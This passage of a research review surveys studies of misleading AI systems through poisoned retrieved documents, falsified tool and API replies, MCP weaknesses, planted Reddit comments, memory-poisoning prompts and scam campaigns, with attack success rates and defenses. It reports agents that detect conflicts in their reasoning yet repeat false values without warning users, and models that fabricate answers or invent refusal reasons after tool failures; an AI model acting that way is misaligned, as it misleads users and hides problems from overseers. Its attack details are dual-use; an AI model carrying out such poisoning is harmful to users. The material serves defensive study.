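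The main result holds up under the human check. Across four small models, the chance of a dangerous recommendation differed by at most about two percentage points depending on whether the model had acknowledged the conflict.

Yu and colleagues also report that dangerous recommendations become more common with model size, rising from 55% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 94% for the largest. This finding is much less secure, because they used a different judge for the largest model, one that exaggerates danger even more, and the human ratings that support the trend come from a small, targeted sample. GPT-4o gave almost no dangerous recommendations under the ordinary prompt. Telling it to reconcile the evidence before answering raised its rate to 7%, and GPT-4o-mini's to 39%, but a similar jump for Mistral-7B disappeared when humans rated the answers.

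Prompting can help some models. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty, its human-rated danger rate fell from 15% to 8%. The same instruction appeared to make Llama 3 slightly worse, though only the automatic judge's ratings support that.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared ten models in the thirteen-attack benchmark. Planted commands succeeded 65% of the time with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 83% to 94% with the other models. Claude's advantage was smaller against false evidence, where the rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded on 79% of questions with Claude and 85% to 95% with the others. In a separate test with agents that retrieve worked examples from memory, the same attack succeeded 66% of the time with Claude and 51% with GPT-4o.

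Differences between models are clearer when there is some true evidence to weigh. When the researchers added five correct texts per question to the Natural Questions collection, CorruptRAG's success rate fell to between 28% (Claude) and 57% (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash). With thirty added texts, it was 14% to 23%. This is a good reason to keep plenty of sound material on important topics, but the test favored the defense. Each added text began with the question itself, a technique attackers also use, and no operator can do that for every question users might ask.

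*DenialRAG* tested more recent models with five single-document attacks on three question sets. GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than the older GPT-4o in all fifteen comparisons. Planted commands succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 36% to 59% on GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 was harder to mislead than GPT-5.2 in fourteen comparisons and tied with it in the other, but the CorruptRAG attack still succeeded more often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-4o for every question set.

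Some of this may be an artifact, because the study counts any response that contains the attacker's answer as a success, even one that mentions it only to reject it. In Korn's data, about 92% of the plain system's responses contained the false answer, and 83% counted as real successes. That gap is too small to explain the rise in CorruptRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 44% with GPT-4o to 82% with GPT-5.2.

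GPT-5.2 can often reject the planted text when prompted to. Instructions to examine the retrieved passages critically cut CorruptRAG's success rate from 80–91% to 16–37%. AstuteRAG, a method that has the model check the passages against what it learned in training, cut the rate to 4–8%. GPT-5.2's high failure rate therefore seems to come largely from how readily it accepts retrieved text by default. AstuteRAG was less effective with GPT-5-mini, where CorruptRAG still succeeded 52–77% of the time, and it can only work for facts the model learned in training.

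TrustRAG, the strongest of the benchmark's seven defenses, has a similar weakness. It filters out suspicious passages and then lets the model draw on its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the rewritten CorruptRAG attack from 88% to 4%, but accuracy was only 70%, compared with 82% for an undefended system with nothing planted. The filter often deleted every passage the system had retrieved. On the version with thirty added correct texts per question, it wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of genuine texts.

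## What happens when an API or tool returns false values?

Korn's agent resisted many false passages, probably because it could search again and find text that contradicted them. An agent that asks a price service for a share price gets back a single number and nothing to compare it with. A successful call also has a valid format and a "success" status whether the value is right or wrong, and $212.40 looks as plausible as $221.40.

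That leaves the model's own knowledge as a check. An agent might notice that a value conflicts with what it learned in training or can work out for itself. Yang and colleagues tested how often agents notice such conflicts in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the study in which a search for Germany's chancellor returns a former one.

### How often agents pass on a false result

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and changed only the part of each tool's reply that mattered for the answer. The models answered 418 factual questions using web search. They summarized papers and novels without seeing the originals, using a sub-agent, a second language model that read the documents for them. They solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor, which ran the programs they wrote.

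The adoption rate is the percentage of cases in which the agent's final answer contains the false content a tool returned. The override rate is the same percentage, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. Suppose an agent receives false values on 100 questions and repeats 60 of them, for an adoption rate of 60%. If the model meets that two-of-three standard on 50 of the questions, and the agent repeats the false value on 20 of those, the override rate is 40%.

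| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
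| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The override rates are more worrying. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II when given altered search results. Whether a fact could have changed since training made little difference. The override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for those that change quickly.

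The 35.5% adoption rate for code probably understates what a careful attacker could achieve, because half of the false outputs also had the wrong sign. Agents adopted 56.3% of the false outputs with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted false logarithms more often than false sums (57% against 13%), presumably because a wrong sum is easier to spot.

Models varied widely in how often they repeated a calculator's false output. The four GPT models could solve 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but reported the false output on 49% to 60% of the ones they could solve. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7% of the problems it could solve, and Muse Glimmer on 5%. A model can evidently learn to reject false calculator output, but that doesn't carry over to other tools, since Muse Glimmer still adopted 68% of plausible false search results.

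The researchers also tried 90 of the search questions on four models they class as frontier: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. None was close to immune, with adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. Each question was run only once per model, so the margins of error are too wide to rank the four.

Agents did worst in the study when they used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, choosing the false answer 94.7% of the time. Like an agent with a single price feed, they had no other source of information.

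### Errors from two tools

Many tasks need one tool to find a fact and another to calculate with it. Yang and colleagues tested six models on 54 such tasks. Accuracy was over 98% when both tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, it fell to 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a web search did.

That is about what two separate chances to fail would produce. In the web search version, agents adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be:

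(1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) ≈ 0.18

The measured accuracy was slightly higher, partly because some runs never received both false values. By the same arithmetic, an agent that depends on five tools and accepts half of their false replies would answer correctly about 3% of the time if all five were corrupted.

Whether a false number comes from a tool or the user can also affect how often models adopt it. Six models adopted 40.2% of false arithmetic results when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the models had no executor in the second and may have done the arithmetic themselves. The effect disappeared for search results, where adoption was 75% through the tool and 77% from the user.

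### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents often made more tool calls when the replies were false, which suggests that they detected a problem. The clearest evidence comes from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available. Yang and colleagues examined the arithmetic runs in which these models reported the false value. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so 7% of the time.

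The figures for noticing a conflict are somewhat high because they include remarks about rounding or formatting. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so it is hard to tell how often that reasoning contains doubts that their answers omit. The lack of warnings is well established, though. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated false content included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search answers, the figure is 1.5%.

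Yu and colleagues found something similar with documents. Noticing a contradiction hardly changed how often a model gave dangerous advice. The final answer is therefore a poor place for people who supervise agents to look for signs of trouble. The model's reasoning is a better place, if the provider makes it available.

### What reduced adoption, and what did little

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six of the models. The figures below are adoption rates for plausible false content (for code, moderately wrong numbers).

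| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the reply with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting replies with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing replies with prior knowledge helped most with search and sub-agents, but it also made the models doubt good information. Their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verification had almost no such effect, so the researchers prefer it. It is a sensible default, but agents that use it still pass on 70% of plausible false search results, so they are not well protected.

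Labeling search results as "low reliability" had less effect, cutting adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, even though the prompt included an instruction to take the labels into account. Adoption was nearly the same whether the false content was attributed to Reddit (72.0%) or Reuters (72.2%). In practice, someone would also have to identify the unreliable results before labeling them.

Further training helped little at best. Fine-tuning on examples of successful answers made all three tested models less accurate when the tool returned correct results, and it made one of them adopt false results more often, by 12 percentage points. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that resisted the false content marked as better, reduced adoption in all three models, but by less than 5 points.

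The researchers also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier could use them to tell false code outputs from correct ones almost perfectly, including in models that went on to report the false ones. Amplifying that signal generally made the models adopt false outputs less often, but accuracy improved little, and at the strongest setting the models also handled correct outputs worse. So the information needed to spot the error is often present in the activations, but nobody has found a reliable way to make the model use it.

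### When the agent can check the original data

An agent that analyzes a company's sales can often read the underlying table as well as use the tool that summarizes it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests whether agents use that access. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the correct reply is Store B, with $450,000. Software between the tool and the agent changes the reply to Store A, with the same amount, but leaves the table unchanged. The agent would miss the error if it checked only whether $450,000 was a reasonable figure, but it could find the error by checking the table's rows.

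Across 118 tasks, a GPT model running in three popular agent frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when tool replies were unaltered and 59% to 67% of the time when they were altered. The true effect of false values is larger, because 14% to 26% of the runs in the altered condition never received one.

Tao and Yin measured how often agents checked a false tool reply, counting only fresh, relevant tool calls made after it. Averaged over three models in three frameworks, agents checked 21% of the time after either a wrong total or a swapped label, and reached the correct answer in 22% and 21% of runs, respectively. After outdated descriptions of the data, they checked 67% of the time and recovered in 65% of runs. Checking usually worked when good evidence was available, so the main problem was that agents seldom checked.

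Running the task again was an effective remedy. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks with altered replies in a single attempt. Running the whole task twice and keeping the second answer raised the success rate to 100%. Giving the first answer to a second run with instructions to verify it raised the rate to only 90%, or 97% with a checklist of things to look for.

The automatic scoring seems to have underrated the verification instructions. When human raters reviewed 20 of the tasks, the success rate for the verification-only method rose from 80% to 100%, the same as for the plain retry. The experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from looking at the data again, with or without instructions to be suspicious. The second look roughly doubled the average time, from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40.

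### One false reply, or a source that stays false

The retry worked so well because the attack stopped after the first false reply. Later calls returned correct data, so an agent that simply started again would probably get the right answer. If each reply is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n replies are all false is:

pⁿ

If each call independently has a probability p of 0.25 of returning false data, three calls will all return false data less than 2% of the time. But a price service that an attacker controls can return the false price every time, which makes p equal to 1, so making more calls doesn't help.

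Tao and Yin tested two kinds of second attempt, a fresh retry and a review of the first attempt, on 24 tasks using public data. With clean evidence, the retry succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and the review in 47. When the researchers corrupted all the relevant values, neither method succeeded in any of its 48 runs.

The researchers also ran 1,572 trials of the two-attempt methods in which each reply had a 25% to 100% chance of being false. In 101 trials, the agent checked and still gave the false answer. Every check had also returned false data in 78 of those. Each of the other 23 trials included at least one unaltered reply, but the researchers could automatically match that reply to the correct answer in only one. These trials provide little evidence that agents ignore correct data after finding it.

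Verification probably helped so little in Yang and colleagues' study because the tools' errors were consistent. Search results stayed false however the agent worded its query, and the code executor multiplied every number in a problem's output by the same factor, so running the calculation again would give the same wrong answer. Asking the executor to print the number 1 would have exposed the fault at once, but there is no obvious equivalent test for a share price.

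A retry therefore protects well against a temporary glitch or an attacker who can intercept only one reply. If the supplier is compromised, the agent needs evidence from another source, such as a second feed. Tao and Yin's agents had an unusually easy task because the original data was available and most tables had no more than a dozen rows.

### What MCP guarantees about returned data

Agents increasingly get their data through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP's *Tools* (2026) specification lets a server declare an output schema, which describes the form of its results. In the specification's weather example, the schema calls for a temperature (a number), conditions (text) and humidity (a number). If a server declares a schema, its results must conform to it, and the software that receives them should check that they do. A false value of the right type still passes this check, such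 as a temperature of 42.5 when the real one is 22.5.

The protocol also has a flag for reporting a failed call, but the server sets it. Returning a false value doesn't in itself cause the server to report an error, and if an attacker has altered the server's data, the server may not detect one. These limits aren't really design flaws, since a general protocol can't check whether a value such as the temperature in New York is correct.

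Each MCP response must repeat the identifier of the request it answers, but the protocol has no built-in way to prove who sent the response (*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, 2025). Many developers add encrypted connections or digital signatures themselves. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of 10,121 MCP servers, likewise describes tool outputs as "not inherently attested" and finds that MCP leaves most security enforcement to individual servers.

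A server can also change after a user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way for the agent's software to detect this. It recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved tool definition. Checking the hash would reveal a rewritten description, but it wouldn't detect a server that keeps the same description and starts returning different prices.

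In practice, users have to trust whoever runs the server, and that person can change without their knowledge. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in mid-2025. They found 212 listings that linked to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 relied on redirects from old account names, which an attacker could claim in the same way. Together, these made up about 1% of the listings in the four registries they checked for the problem. Li and Gao did not take over any servers, and they reported their findings, so some of these vulnerabilities may no longer exist.

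They also found that a value can come from the wrong server without any hijacking. When two connected servers offered tools with the same name, the coding assistant Cursor always called the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. An agent that asked one supplier for a price could therefore receive another supplier's price.

Operators can monitor tool-call traffic for false replies. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded sessions, some with falsified tool replies. Detectors that used only tool names, reply lengths and similar metadata did little better than guessing. One that also used the content caught 82% of the sessions in which only the replies were false, and wrongly flagged about 11% of genuine sessions.

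Those results may overstate the detector's accuracy. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the genuine ones from eight, so the detector could have learned to recognize that model's style. It also judges a session only after it ends, which is too late to stop a trade.

### Missing values

MCP's error flag is more useful when a value is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool never returned a usable answer. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's reply didn't support or invented a reason for refusing, such as a privacy policy.

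Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, but nearly everything depended on whether the tool admitted the failure.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| Value cut off before the end | OK | 3.5% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Outdated or expired value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

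Some of these responses repeated the garbled text as if it were the balance, rather than inventing one. The main results come from one fairly old model, and a related model judged the responses, with humans checking only 30 of them. But Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found much the same pattern with four agents over 2,100 runs. The agents mostly reported the failure honestly when denied access outright, but gave confident wrong answers in up to 38% of runs when given partial data.

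When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the reply, without saying what to do if the check failed, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The model apparently needs explicit permission not to answer. None of the nine agent frameworks that the researchers examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

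An API can also return a correct answer to a question the agent didn't ask. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that 11 of 15 public research APIs silently accept at least one plausible mistake in a request. For example, an agent might ask how many samples meet two conditions but misname one of them. The API ignores the misnamed condition and returns the number of samples that meet the other.

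Agents that were warned about a false API reply still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. When the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, this fell to 18.2%. The warnings come from testing properties that any correct API must have. For example, adding a condition to a search should never increase the number of results.

These remedies work when the reply contains some sign of the problem, or when a few more queries can produce one. A false share price may give no such sign. An agent that has to state whether retrieval succeeded will correctly report that it did, because the tool returned a usable value of the kind requested.

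## Who can alter the web pages that AI systems read, and is it being done?

A web page is easier to corrupt than a price service, because anyone with a free account can change a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article. Knowing which page to change is harder, because an AI system may run dozens of searches for one question, and outsiders can't predict how it will word them.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that the wording of a question often matters little. They ran 176 questions through five deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Three of the agents were open-source (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and two were commercial (OpenAI Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research). The questions covered 11 topics, such as canceling Xfinity internet service, choosing antivirus software, finding Mexican food near Austin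 and investing in cryptocurrency. Within each topic, most questions were rewordings of a few basic requests.

### Different questions, the same pages

Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the open-source agents retrieved came from eight platforms where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Reddit alone supplied more than half of these. An attacker would want a page that comes up again and again, which Zhang and colleagues measure as its recurrence:

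recurrence of a page = questions in the topic for which the agent retrieves it ÷ all questions in the topic

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions on a product-comparison topic, giving it a recurrence of 1. For each open-source agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that came up for two or more questions. STORM found 48 such pages for Xfinity cancellations. For weight-loss supplements, no agent found more than one, probably because health authorities' websites dominate those results.

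Of the 181 editable pages that recurred for STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred for both, so a single comment on one of those 37 could reach users of both systems. All three open-source agents used the same Google search service, so the overlap may be smaller with a system that uses another search engine.

The researchers chose topics where forum advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, so the share of editable pages would probably be lower for a random sample of questions.

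### Thirteen words on one page

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack without changing anything on the live web. Their software intercepted each agent's search results and, whenever the chosen page came up, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract shown with it. For the Austin question, the added sentence praised a restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

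The attack works only if the agent receives the altered text (exposure) and its report then names the invented product (mention). No report named a product without exposure, so:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

For Co-STORM with one altered page, that is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or about 31% of reports. The researchers also tried altering three pages and a whole subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject).

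| Agent | What was altered | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole subreddit | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole subreddit | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
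| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole subreddit | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Altering one page led agents to mention the planted text in 22% to 37% of all reports. The paper's abstract makes the attack look more successful by stating that agents cited the text in 38% to 51% of reports. As the introduction explains and the results show, that range covers only the reports in which agents were exposed to the text.

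The 30% to 53% range that the abstract gives for poisoning an entire subreddit actually comes from a test with three altered pages, and it too counts only reports with exposure. The whole-subreddit attack produced a mention in 20% to 51% of all reports.

Altering more pages doesn't always help the attacker. OmniThink received planted text far more often when a whole subreddit was altered than when one page was, but it named the product slightly less often overall. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text that best match each section of its report, and text added to less relevant threads may not be among them.

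The agents normally read only short extracts from Reddit because the site blocks automated downloads. When the researchers supplied full threads of about 1,000 words, with roughly 130 planted words at the end, the product appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved.

Some features of the experiment favored the attacker. The researchers chose each target by recording which pages that agent retrieved for those same questions. Anyone can do this with an open-source agent, but someone attacking a commercial product would have to rely on their own searches and the citations in the product's reports. The simulated posts also weren't subject to moderation.

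How long a real post would survive varies widely. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

Other features made the attack harder. The planted text always went at the end of the page or extract, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, and it was only 13 words long. In a separate test on the Xfinity questions, a text of about 8 words led to a mention in 15% of Co-STORM's exposed reports, while a text of about 21 words led to one in all of them.

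GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, generated all the reports. A newer model might be harder to fool, although newer models were not reliably so in the tests of planted documents described earlier.

### An invented supplement

Success also depended on the topic. For questions about alternatives to AAA roadside assistance, 67% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and all of STORM's named the invented company. For cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers suspect that models handle an unknown coin more cautiously than an unknown towing company. Each topic had at most a few dozen questions, so these percentages are rough.

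After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit supplement forums reported that companies were already using the forums to try to manipulate AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about compounds with little evidence behind them. The planted text was a comment from a supposed user about switching to a compound that doesn't exist.

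Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower mostly because the questions were more varied and the altered text came up less often. The 10% figure is probably a better guide than 31% to what an attacker could achieve with one comment across a wide range of real questions.

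The researchers describe that 10% as recommendations, but they counted any report containing the compound's name. In one example, the name appeared only in a remark that some users had switched to the compound, though that could still lead a reader to look for it.

### The commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agent, so they counted citations instead. Because both companies run searches on their own servers, a test would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical.

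Gemini cited editable pages 623 times out of 5,157 (12.1%), including one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity that it cited 19 times. OpenAI's agent did so 3 times out of 748 (0.4%). This suggests that OpenAI's agent is much less exposed to this attack, but doesn't prove it, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

The researchers also point to earlier work on GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which outsiders could easily modify 7% to 30% of the sources the models cited. Outsiders could therefore plant text in sources that commercial systems use, but the study doesn't show how often that text would get through.

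### Defenses against planted comments

The simplest defense is to block the eight platforms. When Zhang and colleagues blocked them in Co-STORM, the system used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score from an automatic judge fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

They conclude that blocking makes reports worse, and argue that their measures miss the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurants, but the measured drop in quality is tiny. For medical and financial questions, blocking looks worthwhile. Blocking doesn't protect against falsehoods on an attacker's own website, or on a respectable site that someone has hacked.

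Filtering out odd-looking text failed. Such filters usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as it does with garbled strings. The planted text had lower perplexity than genuine comments, so a normal filter would remove genuine comments instead. A filter that looked for unusually low perplexity would also do poorly. Given one planted and one genuine extract, the best of three detectors would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

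A language model could also screen each extract for signs of promotion. The researchers calculated that checking only the editable pages would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not report how many planted texts this would catch. Because this defense is largely untested, their claim that no defense works without harming quality goes further than their evidence.

They also tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports. On one similarity scale, a manipulated report scored 0.86 against the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on different questions in the same topic scored 0.72 against each other. Comparing repeated clean runs of one question would have been fairer, since two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Even so, one added recommendation changes very little in a report of about 550 words, so overall similarity is unlikely to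 reveal it.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Outside the laboratory, three questions need separate evidence: whether someone placed the material to influence AI systems, whether the systems' answers changed, and whether anyone lost money or suffered other harm as a result.

Microsoft published some of the best evidence of intent in February 2026. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 different manipulative prompts from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The companies put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

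This is prompt injection, but once an assistant saves the instruction, its memory becomes a poisoned source that it may use weeks later to answer an unrelated question.

The wording of the prompts makes the intent plain. Microsoft also found free tools for adding such buttons to a website. Their makers advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

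There is much less evidence that the prompts worked. Microsoft reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own assistant, Copilot. It gives no success rate and no count of people who clicked. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a memory planted in an assistant.

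### False support numbers

Fraudsters can profit more directly by getting a chatbot to give out their phone number. The security company Aurascape (2025) described a campaign that placed false airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. AI search tools then presented the numbers as official.

Spammers have long used similar methods on ordinary search engines. According to Gizmodo's account of Aurascape's findings, the layout is newer. The posts put likely search phrases and the false number into the kind of summary that chatbots tend to produce.

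By September 2026, the practice had apparently spread well beyond airlines. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz had detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. A caller reaches a professional-sounding call center that offers to help with ordinary requests but charges far more than the official price. Thousands of new posts appear every day, and AI systems can keep reading archived copies after a website deletes the original.

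There is good evidence of intent and an obvious way for victims to lose money, but the size of the effect is still unknown. The campaigns targeted 374 brands, but chatbots did not necessarily give out a false number for each one. Globes does not report how many victims there were or how much they lost in total.

Neither Google nor OpenAI treated the findings as a security flaw. Google replied that its vulnerability reward program doesn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

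AI tools can answer the same question differently each time. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half the brands that AI tools suggested changed when researchers asked the same question twice. This variation is a weak reason to dismiss a report of fraud, because if a chatbot gives a false number in one answer out of ten, the scam still reaches a tenth of the people who ask. It makes more sense to ask the question many times and measure how often the false number appears.

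### Scam shops in chatbot answers

The company Podqi measured how often chatbots show shoppers risky websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, summarizes the results, which The Verge first reported in November. Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It then counted the answers that showed risky sites, such as those that impersonated a retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

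Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. If the three chatbots answered equal numbers of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. Smaller brands fared worse, probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

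This is clear evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the sites for chatbots to find. People who run fraudulent shops also want visitors from ordinary search engines and advertisements, and a chatbot that searches the web may simply come across their sites. The test also didn't follow shoppers, so it can't show how many bought anything.

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to clones of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that the cloned sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" ChatGPT's sources, but the clones could also have turned up in its searches without any such plan.

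### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

A growing trade called answer engine optimization or generative engine optimization falls between fraud and ordinary marketing. Traditional search optimization tries to move a page up a list of links. As PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* explains, the newer kind targets the material that an AI system draws on, so that the client's message appears in the answer. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that authoritative wording, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears. Much of this trade is legitimate marketing, but it becomes poisoning when a company invents facts or poses as a satisfied customer.

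A single web page can be enough to change what an AI system tells users. Futurism reports that a BBC journalist wrote a blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, and ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users. In Fractl's experiment, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. Fractl is a marketing agency, however, and the 100% figure is only its best result. Both demonstrations used invented claims that probably had little competition from other pages. Displacing a well-known brand from an answer about cars or banks would be harder.

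In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported complaints from the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about improving one's own body. They said companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were secretly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts. According to an extract of the article on Slashdot, the moderators banned new posts on both subjects.

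The moderators were in a good position to notice coordinated posting, but they inferred the motive, and spam on a popular forum also reaches human customers. Neither account reports a measured change in any chatbot's answers. The ban also meant that genuine users lost a place to discuss those treatments.

Governments have paid for similar work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports in two days. The Guardian reported that the project was meant to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy research group, found that an advertising firm had built the site and received nearly $1 million through subcontracts from the Israeli government.

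The money and the volume are strong evidence of intent to influence AI systems, because a hundred reports that few people would ever read make more sense as material for machines. But the column gives no evidence that any chatbot changed its answers, and chatbots may not use the half a million words if the reports rank poorly in searches.

Lawfare cites an older audit, from July 2024, by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten leading AI models repeated false stories from a Russian influence operation about 32% of the time. The operation's websites posed as local American newspapers. The models clearly spread the stories, but the sites may have been aimed mainly at human readers, and 2024 models are a poor guide to current ones.

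### Falsehoods posted as a protest

The clearest public case of people trying to mislead AI systems and succeeding began as a joke. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the group aims to show how readily AI models present untrue information as fact.

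In June, the group circulated a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which generates short answers from web pages, then showed users an answer stating that Trump was dead. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the system.

It is less certain exactly how the falsehood reached the system. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Press coverage connected the falsehood to r/poisonai, but the system may not have read the group's own posts. A copy on a page that looks like a news site might have been more persuasive than the original joke. No one has shown that the answer caused any loss, and most people could have checked the claim in seconds.

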